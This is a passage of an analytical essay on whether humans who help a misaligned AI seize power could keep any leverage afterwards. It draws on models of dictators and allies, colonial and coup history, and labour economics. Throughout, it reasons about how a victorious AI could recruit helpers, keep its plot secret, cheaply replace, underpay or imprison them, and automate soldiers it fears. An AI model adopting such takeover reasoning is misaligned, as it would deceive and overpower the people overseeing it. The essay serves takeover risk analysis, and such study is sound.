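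Luo finds that such deals are possible only when the limit on the king's power is neither very high nor very low. With a very high limit, the king could become almost unbeatable, which is presumably worth the risk of a revolt. With a very low one, the king recruits the extra soldiers because he knows they would make too little difference for the nobles to go to war over them. An intermediate limit can protect the nobles better than a low one because it gives them a stronger reason to resist early.

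Even then, a deal can fail through suspicion. If the nobles expect the king to recruit more soldiers whatever they do, they may as well fight now, and a king who expects war soon has good reason to recruit. Luo also cites Przeworski, Rivero and Xi, who found that rulers and oppositions can credibly take turns in power through regular elections when their physical force is sufficiently balanced.

A victorious AI would be beyond the upper end of Luo's range, because by definition no human group could stop or remove it. It might still keep its promises, since Luo assumes a ruler who cares only about the spoils and the losses from conflict, and an AI might want other things. But it would lack the fear of a fight that makes the king in the example keep his side of the deal.

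### People who keep their benefits without working

Pensioners might seem to be a counterexample, because governments keep paying them even though they can't go on strike and few would be effective in a riot. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that ordinary welfare programs could also support people who lose their jobs to AI. Americans already move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Unemployment benefits can help them through the change, and programs such as child allowances and health care can reach people whether or not they have a job.

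This is a sound argument about how to design such a system, but it doesn't show that people without work could make a government keep it. The magazine's introduction to the essay points out that most Americans have no job at any given time, but acknowledges that whether the country will provide for them "is another matter entirely."

Most people who don't work still have some leverage because they can vote. In *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?*, Ansell (2026) describes the reaction when he suggested, in a tiny part of a discussion paper, that Britain's wealthiest working pensioners should pay slightly more tax. The shadow chancellor and newspaper columnists attacked him, and outraged pensioners sent emails and handwritten notes. These pensioners still had jobs, but their leverage probably came from their votes rather than from any threat to strike.

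Pensioners also have sons and daughters who work, and younger workers expect to retire one day. A government that stopped paying pensions would anger many of the people whose taxes it needs.

Children don't vote and, in most rich countries, don't work much, but their parents do both. Suppose the tennis club lets members' children play for half price. The children don't vote at the annual meeting or sweep the courts, but ending the discount would annoy the founders' best volunteers. If the founders hired a contractor to do all the sweeping and abolished the annual meeting, the discount would depend mostly on how much the founders liked children.

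An adult with a severe disability and no family may have no leverage, either directly or through relatives. Many countries still support such people, though often poorly. This is evidence that concern for others can sustain a benefit even when its recipients have nothing to bargain with. However, that concern comes largely from other citizens, who have votes and jobs and can put pressure on the government.

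Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have reliably served human interests only because economies, states and cultures needed people to take part. "Only" may be too strong, since some people receive help that nobody needs to give them. But these people all live in societies that still depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so we can learn little from their experience about what would happen to benefits in a society that needed hardly anyone.

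An institution can therefore protect people who have no force, but only if someone who has force has a reason to defend it. The federal government filled this role for Black Louisianans until it lost interest, while parents usually continue to fill it for their children. Without such a defender, habit and procedure may delay the loss of a right, as they perhaps did in Louisiana, but eventually the right lasts only as long as the ruler wants to honor it.

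## How victorious rulers have treated allies they no longer needed

The people who won the vote in the nineteenth century were outside the governments that gave it to them, whereas a misaligned AI's helpers would be insiders, more like officers who help a colonel overthrow a president. Each officer risks his life because the colonel has promised him a ministry, and once the colonel takes power, the officer has to hope that the colonel still intends to keep his promise.

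The officers are in a stronger position than an AI's helpers would be, because a colonel who becomes president still needs people to command the tanks, collect the taxes and protect him from rivals. A victorious AI might need nobody. But the colonel also has a reason to get rid of his officers, who have just shown that they can overthrow a president. An AI that nobody can remove would not have that reason, though it could still betray its helpers simply by not paying them.

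### How a ruler outgrows his allies

No court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and the people who put him in power. Svolik (2009) argues in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* that the allies therefore keep their share of power only while they can credibly threaten to remove him. But the dictator can use his position to gain power at their expense.

Suppose a president controls five regiments and his generals control another five. A coup would succeed half the time, and success would be worth 80 to the generals, so attempting one is worth 40. The president has to leave them at least that much. If he then puts his cousin in charge of one of their regiments, their chance of success falls to 40 percent and a coup is worth only 32. After two more such appointments, the chance is 20 percent and he has to leave them only 16.

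The generals would do best to resist the first appointment, while they are still strong. But the cousin may just be a good officer, and a coup over one regiment would risk everything they have. In Svolik's model, the allies can't see clearly what the dictator is doing, so one who moves in small steps may become too strong to challenge before they act. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still threaten the ruler and "established" once they can't.

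Allies often act against a ruler in time. Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally in the decades after the Second World War. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite a broader count of leadership changes in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008. About two-thirds of those changes broke official rules or established conventions, and about one-third involved overt violence.

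In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Sudduth (2016) doubts that secrecy explains most purges, because many rulers carry them out in public. Saddam Hussein typically announced the names of officers he suspected and had them executed in front of their colleagues. Sudduth argues that allies tolerate a public purge when they are temporarily weak and expect to recover.

Suppose a coup by the ruler's allies would have a 20 percent chance of success this year and a 60 percent chance next year, and success would be worth 90 to them. If the ruler does nothing, he will have to give them 54 next year. If he dismisses enough of their officers now to hold next year's chance down to 20 percent, he will have to give them only 18. They have no reason to rebel over the dismissals, because a coup this year is also worth 18.

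Sudduth argues that allies are weakest just after a successful coup, because everyone has just seen how many armed people support the new ruler. Among 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, those who had come to power in a coup were more likely to purge officers early in their rule than later. Gaafar Nimeiry, who seized power in Sudan in 1969, dismissed three of the officers who had helped him do it. One of them, Major el Atta, launched his own coup, but too few officers joined him, and the government executed him.

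Some rulers underestimate an ally's strength. Uganda's President Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who had helped him crush a rival in 1966. Most of the army still supported Amin, and he overthrew Obote in 1971.

An AI's helpers would also be weak just after the victory, but they could not expect to recover. In Sudduth's model, allies who expect to be weaker later rebel immediately, because they will never have a better chance.

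### Why three allies can be safer than two

Allies can sometimes protect one another. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin study which alliances last when nobody can make a binding promise. In their model, any members who together hold more than half of an alliance's strength can throw out the rest. Those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their strength.

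Suppose three warlords have 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 soldiers. Any two of them could remove the third. But if the smaller two removed the largest, the warlord with 4,000 soldiers would then outnumber his partner and remove him too. The warlord with 3,000 expects this and refuses to take part. The weaker partner in any other pair would refuse for the same reason. None of the three has more than half of the 12,000 soldiers, so they all stay, and the weakest keeps a quarter of the spoils.

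Now suppose the strongest warlord has 10,000 soldiers instead of 5,000. He outnumbers the other two combined, so he removes them both and keeps everything. The other two have as many soldiers as before, but he no longer needs either of them as an ally against the other.

Even the strongest member isn't always safe. If a warlord with 10,000 soldiers joined the original three, their combined armies would outnumber his by 2,000. They would also be willing to remove him, because each could count on surviving afterward.

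The model treats each member's strength as fixed, but it suggests what happens when one of them grows. If the largest army grows from 5,000 to 6,000, the other two warlords still outnumber it and keep their places, but at 8,000 they lose everything. They could stop its commander at 6,000, but they don't, because the middle warlord would then remove the smallest, who therefore gains nothing by helping. The same fear of betrayal had kept all three together.

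The model often overstates the likelihood of betrayal because, under its assumptions, a ruler loses nothing by removing an ally and everyone wants as much as they can get. But an AI's helpers could not protect themselves by joining forces, because a victorious AI is by definition stronger than all of them together, like the warlord with 10,000 soldiers facing two others with 3,000 and 4,000.

### Why replaceable supporters get little

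A ruler who still needs support may not need it from any particular person. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) developed this idea into selectorate theory in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be all the party's members and the winning coalition a few dozen officials.

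Suppose a leader has $1,000, which she could spend on better roads worth $20 to each person in the country or give to her supporters. If she needs only ten supporters, she can offer them up to $100 each, and they would rather have the cash. If she needs 100, she can offer them at most $10 each, and they would rather have the roads.

The ten supporters may get much less than $100 each, though. A rival can promise them the full $1,000 this year, but once in power he will choose the ten people he likes best, who may not include them. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, each supporter has only a 1 percent chance of being chosen. Suppose they value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, and leave the roads aside. The leader can then keep them loyal for about $10 a year each. If the selectorate had only 20 members, each supporter's chance would be one in two, and she would have to pay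 about $18. She would have to pay the full $100 only if the rival were certain to keep all ten.

The tennis club's volunteers were in a similar position once two hundred people were waiting to replace them. But supporters get even the $10 only because a rival might bid for them. A victorious AI would have no rival, so in this calculation it could pay its helpers nothing.

A supporter's place can become more secure over time while its rewards shrink. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) assume that a new leader learns only gradually whom she likes and trusts. Suppose she will want to replace half of her original supporters, and she has a one in five chance of recognizing each of them every year. A supporter's annual chance of losing their place is then 10 percent in the first year, about 5 percent after five years and 2 percent after ten. But those who survive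 have more to lose by changing sides, so the leader can give them less. Melnick and colleagues also found that total benefits fell the longer a leader stayed in power, using data on actual leaders.

Supporters may not help a leader win if they expect him to cheat them afterward. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a ruler who needs captains to fight off challengers. In one example, a challenger appears about once every five years. The ruler collects 90 a year and has promised 2.5 a year to each of 30 captains. His rule is worth a total of 100 to him if he keeps this promise, but 360 if he cheats the captains and takes the whole 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him.

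The threat to sit out the next battle is therefore too weak to make the leader pay his captains. They can trust him only if they meet regularly, find out when he has cheated one of them, and can depose him at once. Myerson concludes that a leader benefits from giving his supporters this power, because otherwise he can't recruit enough of them. A victorious AI could not give its helpers the same power, because by definition nobody can depose it.

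Dictators can also make promises through a political party. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that allies can trust a deal if the party controls who gets political posts and they expect the party to last. But Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such institutions can sustain power-sharing only when the allies could credibly threaten to rebel.

### Which allies rulers remove

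Most allies of successful coup leaders are not purged soon afterward, if we count only complete purges. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) covers 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that came to power through coups between 1948 and 2000. Rulers expelled 31 of them, about 11 percent, from the ruling body and every other powerful office.

Those who had helped most were often at greater risk. Among members with military or security backgrounds, rulers purged 17 percent of the coup's leading plotters but only 3.5 percent of the others. Goldring and Matthews argue that the leading plotters were dangerous because they had already overthrown one ruler, and that they had the strongest claim to share power with the next. The pattern did not hold for civilians, but only nine civilians in the data had been leading plotters.

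These figures probably understate how many allies lost power. They leave out people who lost their seat in the ruling body but kept another office. They also stop when the first ruler falls, which sometimes happened almost immediately, as with the Dominican Republic's triumvirate of 1963, which has the same start and end date. But Baturo and Olar point out that politics among a dictator's officials is often mundane and non-violent, so purges may get more attention than their frequency warrants.

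*To Purge or Not to Purge* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021), a study of 16 regimes, found that dictators were more likely to purge first-generation members of the elite, who tended to have more power of their own. It also reports that dictators tended to imprison these people instead of killing them, partly to avoid retaliation by others.

The Ba'ath Party needed help from officers who controlled the forces around Iraq's president to carry out its coup in July 1968. One of them, Abd al-Razzaq al-Nayif, became prime minister. Thirteen days later, while his main military ally was in Jordan, Ba'athists arrested him in the presidential palace and flew him out of the country. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, the new president, also took over as prime minister.

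Al-Bakr then turned on two generals who had planned the coup with him. He dismissed Hardan al-Tikriti, the defense minister, after Saddam Hussein persuaded him that the general was plotting another coup. A year later, assassins killed al-Tikriti in Kuwait. Al-Bakr also forced out Salih Ammash, the interior minister, and sent him abroad as an ambassador. Al-Bakr had reason to remove these men because they could all still do harm after the victory. But he misjudged the danger from Saddam Hussein, who had played only a small part in the coup and replaced him in 1979.

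A similar fear may explain why Xi Jinping purged General Zhang Youxia, whom observers had regarded as a close ally. War on the Rocks notes that Xi's motive is unclear but argues that a respected and competent officer becomes a risk if he stays in a powerful position for long.

An AI would have no reason to fear its helpers in this way. That might help them survive, but it would not give them a share of power.

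### Mir Jafar and the East India Company

Mir Jafar's bargain was closer to the one an AI might offer, because he betrayed his own side to a foreign power in return for a throne. He was a senior commander under Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal. In June 1757 he made a secret treaty with the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army. The Company would make him nawab, and he would pay it 10 million rupees for its losses when Siraj captured Calcutta, compensate the city's residents, give the Company land nearby and keep the French out of Bengal. At the Battle of Plassey later that month, Mir Jafar's troops stood aside. The Company won and put him on the throne.

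Mir Jafar kept the throne for three years. His payments to the East India Company drained his treasury, his soldiers went unpaid, and he came to depend on the Company's army. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it three more districts. Mir Qasim tried to rule independently and went to war with the Company, which put Mir Jafar back on the throne in 1763. Mir Jafar ruled until he died in 1765.

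In 1765 the Mughal emperor, the nawab's nominal overlord, granted the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and the Company put the nawab on an allowance. The Company cut the allowance from about 5.4 million rupees that year to 1.6 million in 1772.

After Plassey, the Company was not yet ready to govern Bengal without the things Mir Jafar could provide, which were a government that looked lawful and officials who knew how to collect taxes. But he lacked one of the conditions for lasting leverage, because his relatives could fill the same role. The Company brought him back when it needed a cooperative nawab, so his return is poor evidence that it was grateful to him.

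*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay arguing that people could not rely on a deal with a superintelligent AI, cites Mir Jafar's case because the Company soon became Bengal's effective ruler. The case supports the essay's argument that a stronger partner may take over, but the Company did not betray him completely. It made him nawab, and his descendants kept a title and an allowance for more than a century, though they had lost the power to govern, which was the main thing he had bargained for.

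### The Tlaxcalans and Spain

The Tlaxcalans did much better out of their alliance with Spain. Tlaxcala was an independent state in central Mexico, almost surrounded by the Aztec Empire. In 1519 it fought Hernán Cortés's small Spanish army and then joined it. Thousands of Tlaxcalan soldiers helped Cortés capture the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521.

Tlaxcalans later testified that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control over neighboring towns. They did not get the towns and had to pay tribute in maize, but they continued to govern their own province through a native council. In 1535 the Spanish Crown granted Tlaxcala a coat of arms and promised never to hand the province over to a private lord. Some of its privileges lasted until Mexico became independent in 1821, three centuries after the victory.

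After Tenochtitlan fell in 1521, the Tlaxcalans could still do Spain a great deal of good or harm. There were few Spaniards in Mexico, and they relied on Tlaxcalan soldiers in later campaigns in Guatemala and western Mexico. The Tlaxcalans were still winning concessions in 1591, when Spain wanted settlers for its violent northern frontier. Tlaxcala agreed to send 400 families, and in return the settlers received land, freedom from tribute and the right to carry arms and ride horses.

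The Tlaxcalans could also appeal to the Spanish king, who was more powerful than Cortés, and their leaders crossed the Atlantic several times to petition him. The king had his own reason to listen, since he did not want the conquerors of Mexico to become too strong. The law protected the Tlaxcalans partly because protecting them was useful to him.

This protection weakened over time. In *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952), the historian Charles Gibson describes how Spanish settlers moved into the province, demands for money and labor grew, and epidemics killed much of the population. A victorious AI would have no king above it and might have no frontier that it needed people to settle, so its helpers might not get even a slow decline like this one.

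### Rulers who rewarded harmless allies

Some rulers have treated allies generously after making them harmless. In 960, Zhao Kuangyin's troops proclaimed him emperor of China, and he founded the Song dynasty. According to later histories, the following year he invited his leading generals to drink with him and told them he could not sleep because their troops might make one of them emperor too. They gave up their commands in return for estates, honors and marriages into his family. Historians dispute this account, but the emperor did retire his generals peacefully and let them keep their wealth.

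Family ties to the ruler may have helped protect some allies, but they are not always enough. The general Lan Yu had helped found the Ming dynasty, and his niece was married to the crown prince. The prince died in 1392. The next year the emperor accused Lan Yu of treason and had him and about 15,000 other people executed. If the marriage had been protecting Lan Yu, that protection ended when the prince died.

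Custom can also protect an ally when the ruler gives up little by honoring it. In 36 BC, the Roman leader Octavian took over the army of his ally Lepidus and removed him from power, but let him remain chief priest, an office that traditionally lasted for life. Lepidus held it for more than twenty years, long after he had lost the power to harm anyone.

Neither Lepidus nor the Song generals kept a share of power. A ruler can give a powerless ally an estate or a priesthood at little risk, but giving the ally real authority might make him dangerous again. An AI that could not be overthrown would not face that risk, but it might still refuse to share decisions because its helpers could use their share to change what it did.

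A ruler may also reward old allies to attract new ones. Myerson discusses Xenophon's account of Cyrus the Great, who built his following by rewarding his captains generously after victories. Cyrus had more battles to fight, so his generosity was also a way to recruit.

Statistical evidence from Egypt supports the idea that rulers keep people they still need. *Purging to transform the post-colonial state* follows 674 high-ranking Egyptian officials after army officers seized power in July 1952. Those with ties to the deposed king and those in very senior posts were most likely to lose their jobs, while experienced bureaucrats and university graduates were more likely to stay. The new rulers kept these officials because they needed people who could run the country. The officials had served the old government, so their posts were not a reward for helping with the coup.

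Some generosity is hard to explain by any of these motives. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* acknowledges that many rulers have generously rewarded even foreign supporters. It suggests that people sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, because our ancestors dealt with the same partners repeatedly and evolved a dislike of cheating. This is plausible, but the dislike has often been weak when one side was much stronger. Once some tribes in North America could no longer resist, European colonists drove them off land that treaties had guaranteed them, although the colonists mostly kept their agreements with other tribes.

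## What an AI's human helpers could withhold before and after its victory

The Song generals had armies to give up, and the Tlaxcalans had soldiers whom Spain kept needing for decades. An AI's helpers would also start out with things the AI wanted. They could work for it, lend it their access and legal authority, give it money, keep quiet about its plan, and choose not to fight it.

The four conditions for lasting leverage apply to helpers as they did to miners and conscripts. Withholding something must hurt the AI more than the concession would, helpers must be able to withhold it repeatedly, and the AI must have no easy way to replace it or seize it.

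### What helpers spend by helping

Silence is probably the most valuable thing helpers could withhold before the victory. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, and its chance of success is 50 percent while the plan is secret but only 10 percent if someone exposes it. One well-informed helper could then reduce the plan's expected value from 50 to 10 by talking to the police. Like a blackmailer, the helper can repeat the threat until the secret is out. The AI's best defense is to tell each helper very little. Helpers who confess may also go to prison, which makes the threat less believable.

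On the day the AI wins, the value of the helper's silence falls from 40 to zero. The helper still knows the secret, but nobody who hears it can do anything about it.

Access and legal authority lose their value in a similar way. While courts and banks still work, an AI may need a company director to sign contracts or an official to approve a permit. Once a helper has given the AI access, such as the bank clerk's vault code, they often can't take it back. Authority lasts longer, because a director can refuse to sign the next contract, but it comes from institutions that a victorious AI would have replaced. The AI might still want a government that looked lawful, as the East India Company did in Bengal, but Mir Jafar's relatives could provide that for the Company as well as he could.

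Helpers can stop giving money, but they can't recover what the AI has already spent. After the victory, a bank balance would be worth something only if the bank honored it, and the AI would decide whether the bank did.

| What helpers hold | Before the victory | After the victory |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Very valuable, but they can break it only once | Worthless, because nobody can act on the secret |
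| Access and legal authority | Valuable until they open the door or sign | Rests on institutions that the AI has replaced |
| Money | Useful, but the AI can look for other funds | Worth whatever the AI allows |
| Work | Valuable where machines do it badly | Valuable until machines do it cheaply |
| Ability to resist | Strong, because police and armies can join in | Weak, because no human group can remove the AI |

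A coal miner who worked well all year was just as necessary the next year, but a helper who does the job well brings closer the day when the AI needs no help. Helpers could hand over what they have in installments and bargain before each one, but the last installment lets the AI win and leaves them with no more to hand over. Refusing to work and resisting are the only threats with much chance of remaining available to them after the victory.

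### A strike by a thousand helpers

Suppose 1,000 helpers each work 2,000 hours a year for a victorious AI, and machines can do the same work for $5 an hour. If all the helpers stop, the AI has to buy 2 million hours of machine work, which costs $10 million a year. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so the strike costs about one ten-millionth of it, equivalent to half a cent from a $50,000 salary.

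The helpers can't gain more from the strike than it costs the AI, which is $10,000 a year per helper before counting saved wages. If the AI already pays them $4 an hour, the strike saves it $8 million in wages, so its net loss is only $2 million.

A share in ruling would cost the AI far more. Control of just 1 percent of world output would be worth $1 trillion a year, or 100,000 times what the helpers' strike could cost the AI. Recruiting more helpers would make the strike bigger, but it would still cost the AI only $10,000 a year per helper.

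One irreplaceable task would change this. Suppose a tenth of world output depends on a machine that ten of the helpers can repair and no other person or machine can. If they stop work, the AI loses $10 trillion a year, or about $27 billion a day. It would rather give up 1 percent of output than lose 10 percent, so these ten could ask for a great deal. The other 990 would be no better off unless the ten bargained for everyone.

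How long the ten keep this power depends on how hard they are to replace. If machines could learn to do the repair in six months, the strike would cost the AI at most $5 trillion, and it could happen only once. The AI would also have strong reason to start on a replacement before any strike. It could stockpile spare parts, train other people or redesign the machine, much as American planners moved Europe from coal to oil. So it might agree to the 1 percent, pay it for six months and then stop.

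### Which work machines can already do

The $5 machine is closer for some kinds of work than for others. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animated videos. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The test has 240 projects, and the typical one took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

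The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects acceptably in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026. Newer models have come out since, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

Better models explain only part of the rise. The July tests added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. They also let the leading model spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for the others. These changes make the scores harder to compare, but they matter less for judging human leverage, because an AI replacing people would use the best setup available. The $150 limit comes to about $5 per hour of human work on an average project, but most attempts under that limit still failed.

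Many office workers are still hard to replace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. An AI that took power now would need people even for work done entirely on a computer.

The AI would need its human helpers more for physical work, which the Remote Labor Index leaves out and for which there is less evidence. Anthropic reports that its November models made substantial progress on robotics evaluations and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. This suggests that the software for controlling robots is improving, but robots also need motors, hands and someone to repair them. Even with perfect software, an AI would have to build many robots before it could run mines and power stations without people.

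### Why a general strike would stop working

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work and computing power kept growing. The model separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth doesn't require. Food and energy production are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In the model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work to humans.

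Workers would still earn something, because computing power spent on their jobs could have gone to other uses. But if the computing needed for an hour of bookkeeping costs $5, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $5 an hour. The highest wage a worker can get is therefore also the most an employer can lose when the worker leaves.

A strike can do far more damage today than in Restrepo's long run because workers and machines now depend on each other. If a bakery's bakers walk out today, its ovens produce nothing. In the long run, the ovens can bake on their own, so the bakery loses only the bread the bakers would have added. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in the later economy "we would not be missed."

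The output lost in a strike by every worker on earth would depend on how much computing power there was. If computers could do 99 times as much work as all people combined, the strike would reduce output by 1 percent. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, compared with at most 10^18 for a human brain. The strike would then reduce output by less than one part in 10^26.

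Wages needn't fall in the meantime. Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. So helpers could be well paid and still have almost no leverage.

The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, and that workers receive the full value of what they add. In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt the second assumption because the owners of AI might gain overwhelming political power. A victorious AI would already have that power, and could deny everyone the land for a separate zone.

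In Restrepo's model, people who do the last essential task that computers can't do may earn a large premium because they are scarce, but they lose it as soon as computers learn the task. The ten repair workers might therefore be paid the most just before they become replaceable.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a well-known reason to expect that people would still have work. Someone who is worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing whatever they are least bad at. Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of a unit of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor would produce only $200, but it still makes sense to use the human, because using the computer as a doctor would mean losing $2,000 of engineering.

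Restrepo replies that this can't hold for all essential work. If computers did half of the essential tasks and people did the other half, output from the first half would keep growing while output from the second stayed the same, like a factory that made more cars every year but never more tires. Eventually it would make sense to use some of the computers for the tasks people were doing.

Smith also accepts that the argument can fail if AI and people compete for the same energy and land. It works if something restricts AI but not people, such as a shortage of chips. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed because motor vehicles made better use of city space and of the time people had spent looking after horses. Smith expects governments would stop AI from taking the energy people need to live, but no government could do that after a takeover.

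*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) argues that wages could fall below what workers need to live. When only humans can work, wages can't stay below the cost of food for long, because workers would starve and employers would run short of labor. If machines can do the same jobs, the floor is the cost of running a machine, which could be much lower. Computers could also take up land that might have grown food, making food more expensive. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

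These are guesses, and Barnett thinks new technology could keep wages up for many years first. But they are consistent with comparative advantage, which implies that trade benefits both sides but not that either side can live on the proceeds. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the theory doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains.

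Even a good wage would give a helper little to bargain with. Suppose a human doctor produces $200 of value and charges $150. If she refuses to work, her employer loses only the $50 it would have gained. She has a job because the computer is more valuable doing other work, and she can't disrupt that work.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Rulers have needed people for more than their labor. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served people because those institutions needed them. They point out that governments built schools to get educated workers, and that even tax collection depends on most people paying without being forced. On this account, citizens visibly influence a state through elections, but the state's need for its citizens may matter more.

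The part of the argument about the police and the army matters most for helpers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken the restraint that soldiers and police provide because they might refuse orders. Automated weapons, unlike soldiers, have no family in the crowd, and automated surveillance could stop a protest before it grew.

They cite states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is an exception, since it has a great deal of oil and has stayed democratic. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work and to staff its police. Norway shows that good institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens somewhat less, which is a much easier test than surviving when the government doesn't need them at all.

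Surveillance is probably the easiest part of this to automate. Near the end of the East German regime, its secret police had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60 (Page, 2026, *AI and democracy*). AI could watch every citizen full-time without any of these people. Page also cites research finding that local unrest in China increased the authorities' demand for facial recognition technology.

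Fighting still takes more people. Drones have done much of the killing in the war in Ukraine, but humans built, launched and repaired them. If an AI took power before it had weapons that needed no crews, it would depend on human soldiers, and some of its helpers might be among them. Those helpers would then have leverage, like the officers who helped the colonel to the presidency. The AI would also have the same reason to fear them as the colonel had to fear his officers, and so a strong motive to automate their jobs first.

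### How long the AI might need people

The best argument that an AI would always depend on people starts from the fact that some tasks that are easy for people are very hard for machines. A computer can do a day of an accountant's calculations in seconds, but a robot may have trouble folding a shirt. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this difference to Restrepo's model. If some essential physical task is impossible to automate, or needs more computing power than the world will ever have, people keep a fixed share of all income forever. A strike by the workers who do that task would be devastating however many computers there were.

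Bara's numerical example is less extreme. In it, replacing an hour of mental work takes 10^14 computations, replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21, and computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. Computers take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Between those dates, people receive half of all income.

Those dates are not reliable. Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10^22 operations per second but then uses the same number as the total for a whole year. A year has about 32 million seconds, and correcting for this shortens the estimate for physical work from 92 years to about six. But the example replaces only half a million full-time workers. Replacing the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers raises the corrected estimate to about 50 years.

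It also seems unlikely that any essential task is impossible to automate. Human bodies already do all of these tasks, with brains that use very little energy, so automating them must be physically possible. But people could keep doing a task long after machines become able to do it. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that computer chips are improving more slowly than they used to.

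An AI in charge of everything might move faster than this. Automation is expensive today partly because each company has to pay for a system that suits its own small operation, whereas the AI could design one system and use it everywhere. It could also do without much of what people now produce, such as restaurant meals and haircuts, and it could put its own researchers to work on robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could achieve a century of technological progress in less than a decade, though progress would be slower where experiments are expensive or take a long time. Robotics involves a lot of building and testing, so it may be one of the slower fields. The AI might depend on human hands for anywhere from a few years to several decades.

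If the AI still needed human workers after its victory, that would be good news for people in general, but it would help the AI's helpers less than it seems. Suppose the AI needs half a million people to maintain its power lines. It has just defeated billions, many of whom would do the work in return for food and safety. The AI might hire its helpers first and pay them a little more, because they have shown that they will cooperate and some already know the work. But if they asked for a share in ruling, it could replace them within weeks or months, since it would no longer need those particular people.

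The AI might not even have to make concessions to its helpers. Louisiana's landowners needed Black farm workers for decades after 1898 and got their labor without giving them the vote. A ruler who depends on people has a reason to keep enough of them alive and able to work, and helpers could reasonably expect that much while the AI needed them. They could expect a share of power only as long as no other person or machine could do some essential job they did.

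### Whether helpers could revolt

Helpers whom the AI had cheated might try to damage it instead. A revolt by helpers alone would face a worse version of the problem facing the 1,000 townspeople who want to march on the governor's house. The AI would know who all the helpers were and could watch each of them constantly. To organize, a helper would have to confide in others who had already betrayed a much larger group for a reward, and any of them could earn another reward by informing on the plot.

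The helpers would have a better chance of gaining leverage over the AI if they joined with the people they betrayed. The rest of humanity would outnumber the helpers, who might know where the AI's equipment was and which parts were hard to replace. By definition, the two groups together could not remove a victorious AI, but they might be able to inflict losses on it.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a general revolt becomes possible, and that it would destroy 1 percent of a year's output without the helpers and 1.2 percent with them. On output of $100 trillion, their help would add $200 billion to the damage, or an average of $2 billion a year given the 1 percent chance. The AI would therefore gain up to $2 million a year per helper by keeping them out of the revolt, which is 200 times what they could get by striking. These numbers are invented, but they show that helpers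 with inside knowledge might gain more from the threat of joining a revolt than from the threat of a strike.

The defeated population would need a reason to accept the helpers, though. It could promise to forgive them in return for their knowledge, but it would have good reason to punish them and little to gain from keeping the promise once it had the knowledge. Helpers who had already lost by trusting an AI's promise would have to trust this one too.

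The AI could also lock up its helpers, which would be cheaper than paying them. If each helper cost $100,000 a year to hold, all 1,000 would cost $100 million, a twentieth of what their loyalty was worth. Rulers sometimes hesitate to jail popular leaders because crowds may come out to free them, but few people would risk their lives to free the helpers.

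## Whether anything could replace the missing threat

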